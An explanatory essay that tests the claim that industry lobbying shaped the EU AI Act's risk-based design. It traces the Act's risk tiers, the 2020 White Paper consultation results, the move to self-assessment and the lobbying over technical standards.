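# The claim that the EU AI Act's risk-based design was an industry lobbying win

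## The claim and the law it describes

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI, in force since August 2024. It takes a risk-based approach, in which duties grow with the danger that a use of AI poses, so most AI systems carry few or no new obligations. Digital-rights organisations had pressed for a rights-based approach, meaning a law that starts from people's fundamental rights and applies its protections whatever the level of risk. That disagreement led to a stronger claim, that the EU chose the risk-based design over the rights-based one because industry lobbied for it.

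### How the Act works

The Act sorts uses of AI into four groups. It bans some uses outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned uses, including social scoring (rating people by their behaviour), scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

High-risk systems stay legal but carry most of the binding requirements. A system can count as high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift, a toy or a surgical robot. It can also count as high-risk because it serves one of a list of sensitive purposes, such as scoring exams, sorting CVs, deciding who gets a loan or controlling borders. Below the high-risk group are uses with transparency duties only. A company that runs a chatbot has to make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine. Everything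 else, from spam filters to video games, faces no new obligations under the Act.

General-purpose AI models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, have many uses, so they fit badly into categories based on use. Lawmakers gave them a separate chapter, which regulates them by their capabilities, as Tristan Marcelin explains in the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025).

The high-risk rules use mechanisms from EU product law. In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, Kaminski and Selbst (2026) describe Europe's product-safety regime as the core of the whole law. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) traced much of the draft's wording to a 2008 EU decision that serves as a template for product legislation.

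The Act sets general requirements for the maker of software that ranks job applicants, for example on risk management, data handling and human oversight. At the Commission's request, European standards bodies turn these requirements into technical standards, and a maker who follows such a harmonised standard is presumed to comply. Before selling the software, the maker completes a conformity assessment to check that it meets the requirements, often without an outside body. Market surveillance authorities can inspect the software afterwards. Job applicants have no role in these steps and become involved only later, if at all. Aida Ponce Del Castillo (2023) notes in Social Europe's *The AI Act* that people can complain to the authority and ask for an explanation of decisions that affect their rights.

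The law took six years to make. In June 2018 the Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI, with members from companies, universities and civil society. The group produced ethics guidelines and policy recommendations in 2019. On 19 February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper with options for regulation and invited comments until 14 June. It proposed the law on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, amended the proposal, adding a chapter on general-purpose AI among other changes, and reached a political agreement in December 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations were due to apply in stages.

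In May 2026 the EU institutions agreed amendments. The high-risk rules will now apply from December 2027 for the listed purposes and from August 2028 for AI inside products, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, objected in *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that the amended text "emboldens industry lobbying".

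### The rights-based alternative

Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, argued for a different kind of law in February 2021, two months before the Commission's proposal. Three of its staff, Hidvegi, Leufer and Massé (2021), made the case in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, which EDRi republished in March. They argued that a company can sensibly assess the risks to its own operations, but that the Commission's plan would have companies weigh those risks against other people's fundamental rights, which "cannot be put in a balance with companies' interests". The companies would also have a reason to find the risks small.

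Supporters of the plan had cited the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 data-protection law, as a precedent, but Access Now denied that it was one. The GDPR calls for risk assessments in particular situations, such as after a data breach, but its core is a set of rights people have over information about them and duties for whoever uses it. Access Now quoted Europe's data-protection authorities, who had declared during the GDPR negotiations that these rights hold "regardless of the level of the risks". On this reading, risk can determine how much a company has to do to comply, but not whether a person has the right.

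They also doubted that anyone could sort AI systems reliably in advance, because systems that look trivial can do serious harm. Their example was automated gender recognition, software that guesses a person's gender from their face or other features and regularly misgenders trans people. The Commission's White Paper had proposed treating a system as high-risk only if both its sector and its intended use involved significant risks, with possible exceptions for purposes such as hiring. Any system wrongly classed as low-risk under this test would escape proper oversight.

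Access Now wanted to put the burden of proof on anyone who wished to develop or deploy an AI system, in any field, public or private. They would have to show through a human rights impact assessment that the system did not violate human rights. Access Now thought no safeguard was sufficient for some uses, such as identifying people at a distance by their faces. It and 61 other organisations had asked the Commission for prohibitions.

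The scheme still had room for risk. Once an impact assessment was complete, "some form of risk assessment" might determine what should follow from it. The dispute was mainly about whether a rights check should come first, and whether it should cover every system or only those on a list that lawmakers drew up beforehand. The final Act departs from what Access Now asked for by requiring a fundamental rights impact assessment only from certain organisations that deploy high-risk systems.

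*Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025), a law article, disputes the contrast between a rights-based GDPR and a risk-based AI Act. It argues that rights in both laws work in practice as ways of managing risk and balancing interests. If that is right, the GDPR was a weaker model than Access Now supposed, and the EU gave up less by departing from it. This is a strong objection to the idea that rights may never be weighed against anything else. It is a weaker objection to the practical complaint, because GDPR rights cover personal data in general, while the Act's heaviest duties depend on where a system falls in a list.

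### Who blames whom

To Access Now, the Commission's "insistence on protecting innovation and increasing AI uptake at all costs" seemed to be one of the main reasons it chose the risk-based approach. The organisation also argued that companies misdescribe the GDPR and have a vested interest in the systems whose risks they would assess, but it did not allege that companies asked for the approach and got it.

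Two of the three, Leufer and Hidvegi, returned to the subject in a law review article, *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*. It describes the approach as "celebrated by industry" and as a move away from the GDPR's model. Hidvegi had sat on the High-Level Expert Group, so she knew the early discussions firsthand. Still, companies can celebrate a rule they never requested, especially if they had feared a worse one.

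Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying in Brussels, would be the source most likely to make the strong claim. Camille Schyns (2023) wrote the group's report on the Act, *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, largely from documents the group obtained under freedom-of-information rules. Of the basic logic that more sensitive applications should meet more requirements, Schyns writes, "Few disagreed with this". The dissent she records came from over a hundred NGOs, who thought that the bans and the high-risk duties did not go far enough.

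Schyns identifies other gains for industry. Lawmakers had postponed the question of general-purpose AI and narrowed the definition of an AI system, and the bodies that write the technical standards were full of company representatives. Corporate Europe Observatory, citing earlier research, also alleges that large technology companies lobbied for self-assessment of high-risk systems and exerted influence through the expert group while the Commission was drafting the law. Self-assessment, the specific request it names, concerns who checks a system, not whether the law should have tiers.

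Corporate Europe Observatory's later statements make a similar argument. Its *Byte by byte* (2023) says technology companies largely prevented requirements for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. That December, its *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) referred to "a victory in watering down the AI Act", because companies could now judge for themselves whether a system posed a high risk. "Watering down" implies an earlier, stronger version, which was the Commission's own risk-based proposal.

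*Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, published by Social Europe in November 2023, comes closer to the claim when it describes the risk-based approach as "a Big Tech talking point" for keeping the development of foundation models unregulated. By then the approach had been the Commission's stated policy for more than three years, and companies were using it to resist regulation. BusinessEurope, a business federation, had done the same when it warned, in words Schyns quotes, that broad rules for general-purpose AI defied "the logic of the EU's risk-based approach".

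In the Heinrich Böll Foundation interview *It doesn't have fundamental rights front and center*, EDRi's representative Sarah Chander said that the 2021 draft put the needs of businesses before those of people. During the earlier consultation, the network had published a guide, *Public consultation on the “White Paper on Artificial Intelligence”* (2020), which suggested answers "based on upholding human rights first and foremost". The guide is good evidence of what EDRi wanted, but hardly of whose lobbying succeeded.

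The popular version of the claim goes further than its sources, because neither EDRi nor Corporate Europe Observatory appears to have published a text arguing that industry secured the risk-based design through the White Paper consultation.

Other critics focus on who benefited. Liberties, a European civil-liberties organisation, concluded in April 2024 that the Act failed to protect the rule of law, instead "prioritising industry interests, security services and law enforcement bodies". Ponce Del Castillo, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, called the law "a deregulatory regulation". Like Access Now, she attributed the motive to the institutions themselves, arguing that the Commission and the Council had wanted from the start to restrict the sector as little as possible.

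### Resemblance, cause and benefit

"Industry won" can mean that the law resembles what companies asked for, that companies caused it to take that shape, or that they profit from it. These do not always go together. A law may resemble an industry's request because nearly everyone asked for the same thing. Companies may profit from a law they fought if it burdens their competitors more.

It is not simple to establish that industry benefited, either. *The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, says that many of the key provisions delegate critical regulatory tasks largely to AI providers themselves, which sounds like a gain for providers. But the members of DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, evidently liked the product-safety model better than the Act's use of it. DIGITALEUROPE (2025) praised the model for the predictability it has long given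 manufacturers, and in the same paper asked the EU to stop applying the Act directly to machinery, medical devices and radio equipment.

Causation is the hardest part of the claim to show. Lobbying can only have caused decisions that came after it, and the Commission announced its preference for a risk-based approach on 19 February 2020, the day before the White Paper consultation opened. Responses to the consultation, which ran until 14 June, could still have changed the boundaries of the risk tiers or who carries out the checks, but they cannot explain why the Commission chose a risk-based approach. Evidence that lobbying led to that choice has to come from 2018 and 2019.

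To support the claim, the Act should also match what industry requested in substance as well as wording. "Risk-based" describes both the White Paper's two-part test and the final Act's list of purposes, and a company might want one and dislike the other. A specific demand that appears in the Act as a specific rule is therefore much stronger evidence than a shared term.

Industry's influence explains less of the Act's risk-based design if many others wanted it too. The consultation helps show whether they did, because it gathered views from beyond industry. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023) reports that it drew 1,216 contributions, from NGOs, public bodies, academics and private citizens as well as companies. Some critics also supported a risk-based design. In November 2021, 114 civil society organisations (2021) called the Act's risk-based approach "dysfunctional", but the first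 goal on their list was a "cohesive, flexible and future-proof approach" to risk, so they were asking for the design to be repaired rather than scrapped. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, who criticised a good deal in the draft, likewise thought it sensible to have different rules for different levels of risk.

The final question is whether industry lost on other points, since companies able to dictate a law's design ought to have won many of the smaller fights as well. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper supported by the technology lobby group CCIA Europe, Ebers argues that the Act is not truly risk-based. It would be odd for a lobby that believed it had obtained the design it wanted to support such a study, though the argument is Ebers's and not necessarily CCIA Europe's. Defeats of this kind help to show the limits of industry's influence, but they do not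 rule it out.

Even if the claim passed all of these tests, there would be another plausible explanation for the law's design. Access Now's explanation was that the Commission wanted innovation and uptake for its own reasons, and EU product law gave officials a ready template. Officials with those aims could have written much the same law without any lobbying. To distinguish the two explanations, we would need a case in which an institution changed its position after companies asked it to, when few others were asking.

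## The risk tiers: where they came from and what the 2020 consultation said

The idea of tying AI rules to risk is older than the Commission's White Paper. By the end of 2019, Canada's federal government, a panel advising the German government and the Commission's own High-Level Expert Group had all worked on versions of it.

### Earlier versions

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers software that federal departments, rather than companies, use to make or recommend decisions about people, such as whether to approve an application. Canada was among the first countries to introduce a regulatory framework for AI, according to *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the Brussels think tank CEPS led for the Commission. Under the directive, a department has to complete an Algorithmic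 Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of several levels, and the requirements increase with the level. Departments therefore assess each system before they know its level. Access Now later proposed a similar order of steps for the whole economy.

In 2019, Germany's Data Ethics Commission, the government's advisory panel, proposed a five-level scale that ranked systems by how much harm they could do, whatever the sector. Systems at the bottom would face no special rules, and the panel wanted a full or partial ban on those at the top.

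The High-Level Expert Group gave the Commission similar advice in its June 2019 policy recommendations. It wanted the type of risk to determine how strictly regulators intervened. It also called for several classes of risk and a precautionary approach to risks that society should not accept.

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) already contained the risk-based plan when the consultation questionnaire appeared alongside it, so any lobbying behind that basic choice must have happened earlier. The Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) traces the main requirements for high-risk systems to the expert group's ethics guidelines, so anyone with influence in that group had an early chance to shape those requirements.

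### The White Paper's two steps

The White Paper's test of sector and use was cruder than the German scale, because it had only two levels. Its risky sectors included healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector. A hospital's appointment-scheduling software would meet the sector condition but normally not the use condition, because a scheduling fault rarely does serious harm.

Like hiring, remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features) would count as high-risk in any sector. Makers of low-risk systems could join a voluntary labelling scheme.

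### Answers to the questionnaire

The consultation question closest to a vote on the tiers was whether new compulsory requirements should apply only to high-risk applications. In the interim results, 42.5% of respondents wanted that limit and 30.6% were sceptical of it, according to *Commission*, Wahl's 2020 note in the law journal eucrim.

Support was higher among businesses. Science|Business, a research-policy news outlet, quoted the Commission's finding that 54.6% of respondents from industry and business agreed with the limit. *What rights matter?* (Niklas and Dencik, 2021) counts 352 replies from companies and business associations out of 1,215. If both percentages cover all the replies, about 38% of the other respondents also agreed, and those respondents made up nearly two thirds of the limit's supporters. This rough calculation makes it hard to describe the high-risk limit as a demand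 peculiar to industry.

Science|Business reported the 54.6% as a slim majority of companies in favour of new legislation for high-risk AI, but it could equally be read as a majority against new legislation for all other AI. A company could easily hold both views.

In the 2020 consultation, 42% of respondents wanted a new regulatory framework, 33% thought changes to current legislation might be enough, and only 3% were content with the law as it stood. In the European Commission's breakdown by type of respondent, 40% of small and medium-sized companies saw a need for new legislation, 37% saw gaps in existing law and 16% were satisfied with it. Among academic and research institutions, the figures were 48%, 35% and 2%. Large companies and business associations were about twice as common among the satisfied respondents as in the whole sample, but most large companies still called current legislation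 insufficient.

Opinion differed more over remote biometric identification in public spaces. Among citizens, 55.4% supported a general ban, as did 29.5% of civil-society respondents. Business respondents most often had no opinion (30.2%), while 23.7% would have allowed the technology in certain cases and under conditions. The European Commission decided against a complete ban because it would have ruled out some security uses, such as responding to an imminent terrorist threat. That reason concerns policing, although the decision also suits companies that sell the software.

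All these results depend on what the Commission asked. Niklas and Dencik, who analysed submissions from 74 organisations, found that the questionnaire gave limited scope for raising human rights. Respondents could agree that AI might breach fundamental rights or lead to discrimination. Those who preferred a scheme like Access Now's could reject the high-risk limit but had to explain the alternative in their own words. The survey is therefore better evidence that respondents accepted risk tiers than that they preferred them to a rights-based law.

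Respondents still brought up rights often, using the phrase "fundamental rights" 249 times and "human rights" 217 times. In the sample that Niklas and Dencik read closely, every NGO and trade union prioritised human rights. Business organisations mentioned them less and often discussed them in terms of technical procedures, as Google did when it described checking training data for bias.

Some organisations tried to use the tiers to protect people's rights. REIF, which represents French social-security institutions, wanted the law to treat the whole of social security as a high-risk sector. NJCM, a Dutch association of human-rights lawyers, warned that automated systems for allocating medical resources and waiting times could put patients' rights to health and life at high risk. The Commission partly met REIF's request by classing systems that evaluate eligibility for social-security benefits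 as high-risk.

### What the position papers said

Respondents could also submit their own papers, which had room for more detailed views. Renda and colleagues analysed 408 of them, recording up to three central points from each. A trade association that disliked the two-step test but gave more space to liability, funding and data would therefore not be counted among the test's critics. Because of such omissions, Renda and colleagues attach "at least" to their counts.

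The definition of "high-risk" was the most important point for many respondents. In at least 74 papers, or 18%, respondents of every type called it unclear or said it needed improvement. Many thought two risk levels were too few. At least six recommended the German five-level scale, and others suggested a matrix combining the severity of a possible harm with the degree of human control over the decision. Some found the definition too broad, and others found it too narrow.

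At least 19 papers called the two-step test inadequate. At least five business associations and large companies argued for judging risk by the context in which a system operated rather than by sector. Smaller firms may have disagreed, but only three discussed risk assessment, two of which expressly supported the sector approach.

In its 2021 proposal, the Commission replaced the separate sector step with a list of particular purposes, grouped under broad areas such as employment. It also added the tiers for bans and transparency duties, which brought the design closer to the German scale. Large companies had asked for a move away from sectors, but Access Now had attacked the same test, so it is unclear from the change whose objections persuaded the Commission.

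The Commission also replaced the proposed voluntary label for low-risk systems with voluntary codes of conduct led by industry. At least 11 business associations had doubted the label's value, because of its likely cost or because they expected it to have little effect, while at least four large companies had favoured it. Other respondents feared that it would confuse consumers. The change looks like a gain for the associations, but industry did not have a single position.

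At least 31% of business papers broadly agreed with the White Paper on the requirements for high-risk systems, compared with 21% of NGO papers. This gap may reflect who chose to comment more than who approved. Only 38% of NGO papers discussed the requirements, so more than half of the NGOs that discussed them agreed. By comparison, 73% of business associations and 59% of large companies took a position.

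Access Now's alternative attracted few explicit supporters in this analysis. At least 42 papers stressed fundamental rights, but only six of these argued for human rights impact assessments, which would have put a rights check first. At least five of the six came from NGOs. The true number of papers supporting the assessments could be higher because of the three-point limit.

Businesses and NGOs were further apart on two other subjects. At least 24 business papers said the definition of AI was too broad and five said it was too narrow, whereas four NGOs found it too broad and eight too narrow. The definition directly affects the tiers because software outside it cannot be high-risk. At least 19 papers across all groups supported a ban on remote biometric identification, but only one of the 34 business papers that mentioned the technology did.

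### How far apart companies and others were

*AI Regulation in the European Union* measures the differences between the groups more systematically. It excludes replies from private citizens, respondents outside the EU and those who did not identify themselves, leaving 505 submissions, 201 of them from business. It then examines how respondents rated the importance of six mandatory requirements on a scale from 1 to 5. These covered training data, record-keeping, information about the system, accuracy, human oversight, and liability and safety rules.

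The estimated average was 4.18 for business, 4.54 for academic institutions, 4.72 for NGOs and 4.76 for a mixed group that included trade unions and public authorities. Business wanted less demanding rules than the other groups, but its average was still closer to the top of the scale than to the middle. The gap between business and NGOs was wider on a separate set of questions about the dangers of AI, where business averaged 3.92 and NGOs 4.60.

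Technology companies wanted rules about as strict as other companies did. They averaged 4.06, against 4.22 for other companies, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Country mattered more than whether a company was in technology. Business and other groups gave similar answers in countries where the commercial AI sector was weak, and differed more where it was strong.

The scores measure respondents' preferences, and the paper leaves their influence to later research. None of the six questions asks whether the requirements should apply only to high-risk systems, so a high score does not show support for the tiers. The answers were also given before the Commission wrote its proposal, so they cannot show whether it changed course in response. A company might also give moderate answers in public but make stronger demands in private meetings.

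### Governments and public bodies

Public institutions also adopted the language of risk. In October 2020 the European Council, where the EU's heads of government meet, called for a clear determination of which AI applications should count as high-risk. The same month, 14 member states asked the Commission in a joint paper to make high-risk status the exception. Industry wanted much the same, and the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2020) had supported a risk-based approach with narrowly targeted rules. But governments, unlike trade associations, vote on EU legislation, so the Commission had reason to heed the 14 whatever companies thought. Their agreement with industry could reflect lobbying in national capitals or a shared wish for growth.

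The European Parliament also accepted a high-risk category in its resolution of October 2020, but it wanted more requirements for the systems in it. According to the European Commission, these included social responsibility, gender equality, environmental sustainability and a right to seek redress. The Commission left out the first three because it considered them too vague for a legal act or too hard to put into practice, and it thought separate liability rules or existing law would deal with redress. The two therefore disagreed about how much to require of high-risk systems, and the Commission's narrower list also happened to be lighter for companies.

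Two bodies with no commercial stake in AI also discussed it in terms of risk. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, recommended in April 2020 that risk-management processes detect and prevent harmful uses of algorithmic systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, did not reject risk classification in its June 2020 opinion on the White Paper, but it wanted a more robust and nuanced scale, and protection against harm to communities and society as well as to individuals.

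Most of these statements came after the White Paper, so some of the institutions may have adopted the risk framework because the Commission had already proposed it. The German panel made its proposal before the White Paper, which makes it better evidence that people could arrive at risk tiers without following the Commission. The panel also wanted to ban the most dangerous systems, which does not fit easily with the idea that tiers were simply a way of keeping regulation light.

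### The Commission's reasons

Before proposing the Act, the European Commission compared five options: a voluntary label, separate rules for particular sectors, one law with binding requirements for high-risk systems, the same law plus codes of conduct for other systems, and binding requirements for all AI regardless of risk. It chose the high-risk law with codes of conduct because it considered it proportionate to burden companies only where a system was likely to pose high risks. Applying the requirements to all AI would have given the maker of a spam filter the same duties as the maker of software that screens job applicants.

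None of the Commission's five options began with what Access Now wanted, a human rights assessment that could stop a system from going ahead. The broadest option extended the same requirements and conformity checks to every AI system, so the Commission was comparing a narrow and a wide version of its own model.

The Commission gave commercial as well as protective reasons for acting. Of the six problems it identified, three concerned people's safety, their fundamental rights and the weak powers of the authorities meant to protect both. The other three were legal uncertainty that discouraged businesses, public mistrust that would slow AI development in Europe, and national laws that would divide the EU's single market.

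The European Commission thought that other kinds of AI could face a backlash like the one against facial recognition, and that public pressure would then lead member states to pass conflicting laws. In March 2020 a market-research firm had predicted growth of 14.5% a year for facial recognition. Three months later, after claims that such systems were discriminatory, IBM stopped selling them, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police.

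The political scientist Regine Paul explains the EU's use of risk regulation as a form of market-building. The Commission's reasoning fits that account well. Common rules for the riskiest systems would reassure buyers and remove differences between countries, while most AI products would face no new duties and could circulate freely. Paul's explanation, like Access Now's, attributes the motive to the officials themselves. It does not rule out lobbying, because officials who want a thriving market are likely to listen to the companies they expect to supply it.

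## Safety checks, standards and rights protections: what was asked for and what resulted

Companies and civil-society groups disagreed more about the rules for high-risk systems than about whether to have a high-risk tier. They disagreed over who should check a system before sale and what people could do if it treated them unfairly. Software that ranks job applicants is a good test case because it counted as high-risk at every stage from the White Paper to the final Act.

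### The White Paper's plan

The European Commission wanted an "objective, prior conformity assessment" to verify that hiring software and other high-risk systems met the White Paper's requirements. This might include tests, certification and checks of the algorithm and its training data. Member states could entrust the assessment to notified bodies, the organisations that governments approve to check products. The Commission argued that independent assessment would increase trust and ensure objectivity.

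The plan was tentative. In its questionnaire, the Commission asked respondents to choose among several methods, including self-assessment before sale and an external procedure, so it was considering self-assessment before any company recommended it in the consultation.

### What companies asked for

AmCham EU, which represents American companies in Europe, made the request closest to what the Act contains. In its *Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), it supported self-assessment before sale, followed by market surveillance and investigations where authorities suspected problems. It warned that conformity assessments before launch could burden businesses and deter them from offering new services in Europe.

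Google welcomed the Commission's "proportionate, risk-based approach" in its summary, *Responding to the European Commission's AI white paper*. It wanted existing regulatory reviews, such as those for medical products, to cover AI. For high-risk uses outside those reviews, which it expected to be rare, it proposed guidance that would enable "robust upfront self-assessment", possibly with more scrutiny after launch. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that Google's full 45-page submission asked for any new rules to build on existing legislation. Product reviews do not cover hiring software, so under Google's plan the software's maker would have assessed it.

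DIGITALEUROPE (2020) largely agreed with the tiers but doubted that mandatory checks before sale were the best tool. It argued that any new checks should be self-assessments and should apply only where there was a serious risk of significant harm to health and safety. Read literally, that would have exempted hiring software, because its usual danger is discrimination rather than injury. However, DIGITALEUROPE accepted that the law should deal with AI whose poor training data led to racially unequal results, for instance by setting accuracy thresholds across demographic groups.

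The US Chamber of Commerce was more hostile. Razis (2020), summarising its response, wrote that a new conformity regime could be a "significant bottleneck" and that companies would be reluctant to let outsiders inspect their algorithms and data. The Chamber wanted a thorough review of existing law before the Commission wrote anything new.

Orgalim (2020), which represents manufacturers in Europe's technology industries and had a seat on the High-Level Expert Group, went further. It saw "no need for horizontal AI legislation", that is, for a single law covering all sectors. That September, in *Digital transformation* (2020), it backed a non-legislative option that would leave the initiative to industry.

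At least one industry group, Orgalim, therefore lost on whether to have a law at all. The companies and associations that discussed checks before sale agreed more, since none wanted a new examination by an outside body.

### What EDRi asked for

EDRi's main paper, *Recommendations for a Fundamental Rights-based Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Chander, 2020), started from the different question of which uses of AI should be legal, and it proposed tests of legality. Developers would have to specify a system's use and purpose and give scientific or policy evidence for it. Public-sector systems would also need democratic oversight, involving national parliaments and perhaps boards of citizens.

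Some uses would be illegal regardless. Chander's list covered:

- indiscriminate biometric surveillance in public spaces
- AI that alone decides who gets essential public services
- analysis of emotions or sensitive traits in delivering those services
- predictive policing
- AI at borders or in tests on marginalised groups
- autonomous lethal weapons
- general scoring of citizens

Operators would then have to publish a human rights impact assessment for every system that passed the legality tests. Chander rejected the split between high and low risk as a loophole, but she also wanted a narrow definition of AI that left out "mundane and simplistic applications". Businesses that also wanted a narrower definition would have had fewer products regulated under it. For EDRi, a narrow definition made it more workable to apply strict rules to all the systems it covered.

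In its questionnaire answers, EDRi named hiring systems that may perpetuate inequalities as a major concern. It asked for external, independent bodies to verify compliance as far as possible, and for the power to halt a deployment that failed its impact assessment.

The table compares these requests with the Commission's 2021 proposal and the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Item | White Paper | Industry requests | Civil-society requests | April 2021 proposal | Final Act |
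|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before sale | Mandatory for high-risk systems | Existing reviews first (Google); only for grave safety risks (DIGITALEUROPE) | Rights checks for every use (EDRi) | Mandatory for high-risk systems | The same, with exceptions under Article 6(3) |
| Who does them | Possibly notified bodies | The company | Independent bodies where possible | The provider for most listed purposes | Largely unchanged |
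| Standards | An aid to specifying requirements | A central role, with a presumption of compliance (DIGITALEUROPE) | No voluntary or self-regulatory substitutes for law | Harmonised standards with a presumption of compliance | The same, plus a call for balanced participation |
| Bans | None, but a debate on biometric identification | Allow biometric identification, with guidance (AmCham EU) | Seven groups of uses | Four practices | Eight practices; a ninth followed in 2026 |
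| Rights impact assessments | None | Risk assessments by developers and deployers (DIGITALEUROPE) | Mandatory and public for all applications | None | Mainly public bodies, providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers |
| Complaints and redress | Effective judicial redress | "Little to no gaps" in liability law (DIGITALEUROPE) | Individual and collective complaints to rights bodies | No individual right to complain | A right to complain and a right to an explanation |

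### From outside checks to self-assessment

The Commission's 2021 proposal let the provider of recruitment software do the conformity assessment itself, and the final Act keeps this procedure. The provider checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the legal requirements, signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark, and registers the system in an EU database. No outsider has to examine the training data before an employer buys the software.

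The Act still requires an outside check for AI in products that already need one, such as many medical devices, and for certain biometric systems if the provider has not fully followed harmonised standards.

In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory calls self-assessment "an important win industry secured". The sequence of events supports this better than anything in the design of the tiers does. The Commission leaned towards independent assessment in February 2020, AmCham EU and others asked for self-assessment in June, and the proposal of April 2021 included it. The Commission said it chose self-assessment because AI was changing quickly and expertise in auditing it was only beginning to accumulate. That was a real difficulty in 2021, but companies also had an interest in making the same argument.

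The Act was still stricter than some companies wanted. Google had proposed guidance for the uses that existing reviews did not cover, but the Act sets binding requirements. Providers who breach them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Under the 2021 proposal, a system with a listed purpose was automatically high-risk. Article 6(3) of the final Act lets the provider conclude that such a system poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. A tool that converts CVs into a common format might be exempt.

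Software that ranks applicants should not qualify for the exception, because the exception never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate people. But the provider first judges whether its own product profiles people. It must document its reasoning and, under the Act as adopted, register the system. An authority can later overrule the provider, and can fine it for misclassifying the system to escape the rules.

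The exception resembles a common request from companies. AmCham EU had asked for risk assessments that considered how a business used an application, and DIGITALEUROPE wanted developers and deployers to carry them out. EDRi's warning about a loophole also applies, because nobody outside the company has to agree before the system goes on sale.

### Why the EU used product-safety law

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and they give it no general power to protect fundamental rights. The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to align national laws so that the internal market works. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies a second basis in Article 16, the treaty's provision on personal data, which lawmakers needed for the limits on police use of biometrics.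 In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe the outcome as a mix of trade policy and broad rights concerns in a structure that many information lawyers would find unfamiliar.

The EU already had a working system of product law to use alongside its power to regulate the internal market. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the Act as a module in a framework that governs over 70 regulations and directives, on goods from toys to pressure vessels. Article 74(1) of the Act brings AI into this system by extending the word "product" in the EU's market surveillance regulation to include AI systems. The White Paper had already cited the framework's founding decision of 2008 as a model for conformity assessments, so the Commission cannot have got the idea from the consultation.

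According to *Digital Transformation* (2022), Orgalim, which represents manufacturers, and other industry groups were urging lawmakers by September 2022 to preserve the framework's concepts in the AI Act. Two years earlier, Orgalim had wanted no AI law. Its later lobbying looks more like an attempt to keep a coming law familiar than the source of the law's design.

The treaty only partly explains the Act's design, because a law based on the internal-market power could also have put individual rights at its centre. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which preceded the GDPR, rested on that power, yet it gave people rights over their data and had no conformity assessments. Product law does not require self-assessment either. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that firms may assess some products themselves, with or without European standards, or have an approved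 outside body verify them. The Commission therefore still had to decide which of these methods would apply to hiring software after it chose the product-safety model.

In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) call the law a hybrid of product safety and fundamental rights protection, and argue that the combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two traditions. Product safety usually treats risk as the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity. That works reasonably well for a battery that may catch fire, but less well for software that ranks job applicants and gives slightly lower scores to people with career breaks. Each deduction may seem trivial, and a rejected applicant may never learn of it, but over thousands of vacancies the software could keep many mothers out of work.

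*Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that a system's possible harm to rights is an essential criterion for placing it in one of the Act's risk tiers. But once a system is in the high-risk tier, its provider has to reduce the risks to an "acceptable" level. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls this "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights".

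### Who writes the standards

The Act does not specify how large a difference between men's and women's scores is acceptable in hiring software. Technical standards may have to set that limit, or at least provide a procedure for finding and reducing bias. Kaminski and Selbst call the Act a "legal exoskeleton" because its hard law surrounds these softer standards.

In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on ten aspects of AI. Their joint committee, JTC 21, does not publish its membership, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources for people involved and found 143. Of these, 54 represented corporations and 24 consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13, or 9%, from civil society. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for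 European companies, and nearly a quarter for American ones.

The sample is incomplete, as the Commission told the group that more than 200 experts took part. It may also overrepresent consultants, if they are more likely than others to advertise their membership on LinkedIn. But the Commission acknowledged that industry supplied the majority of participants. It called this a functional feature of highly technical standards and said that civil society clearly had more experts involved than for other safety laws. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission defended the process, calling transparency a key principle.

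National delegations vote on the drafts, so the number of participants does not translate directly into votes. The four organisations that receive EU funding to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment cannot vote. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. One unnamed expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager.

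According to another unnamed expert, large American technology companies pushed for an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, to become the European standard on quality management. The standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, which could let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its profits. The Commission confirmed that this did not match the Act. After a dispute that lasted more than a year, the committee agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary. The companies were able to set the starting point for the work, but they did not get the standard adopted unchanged.

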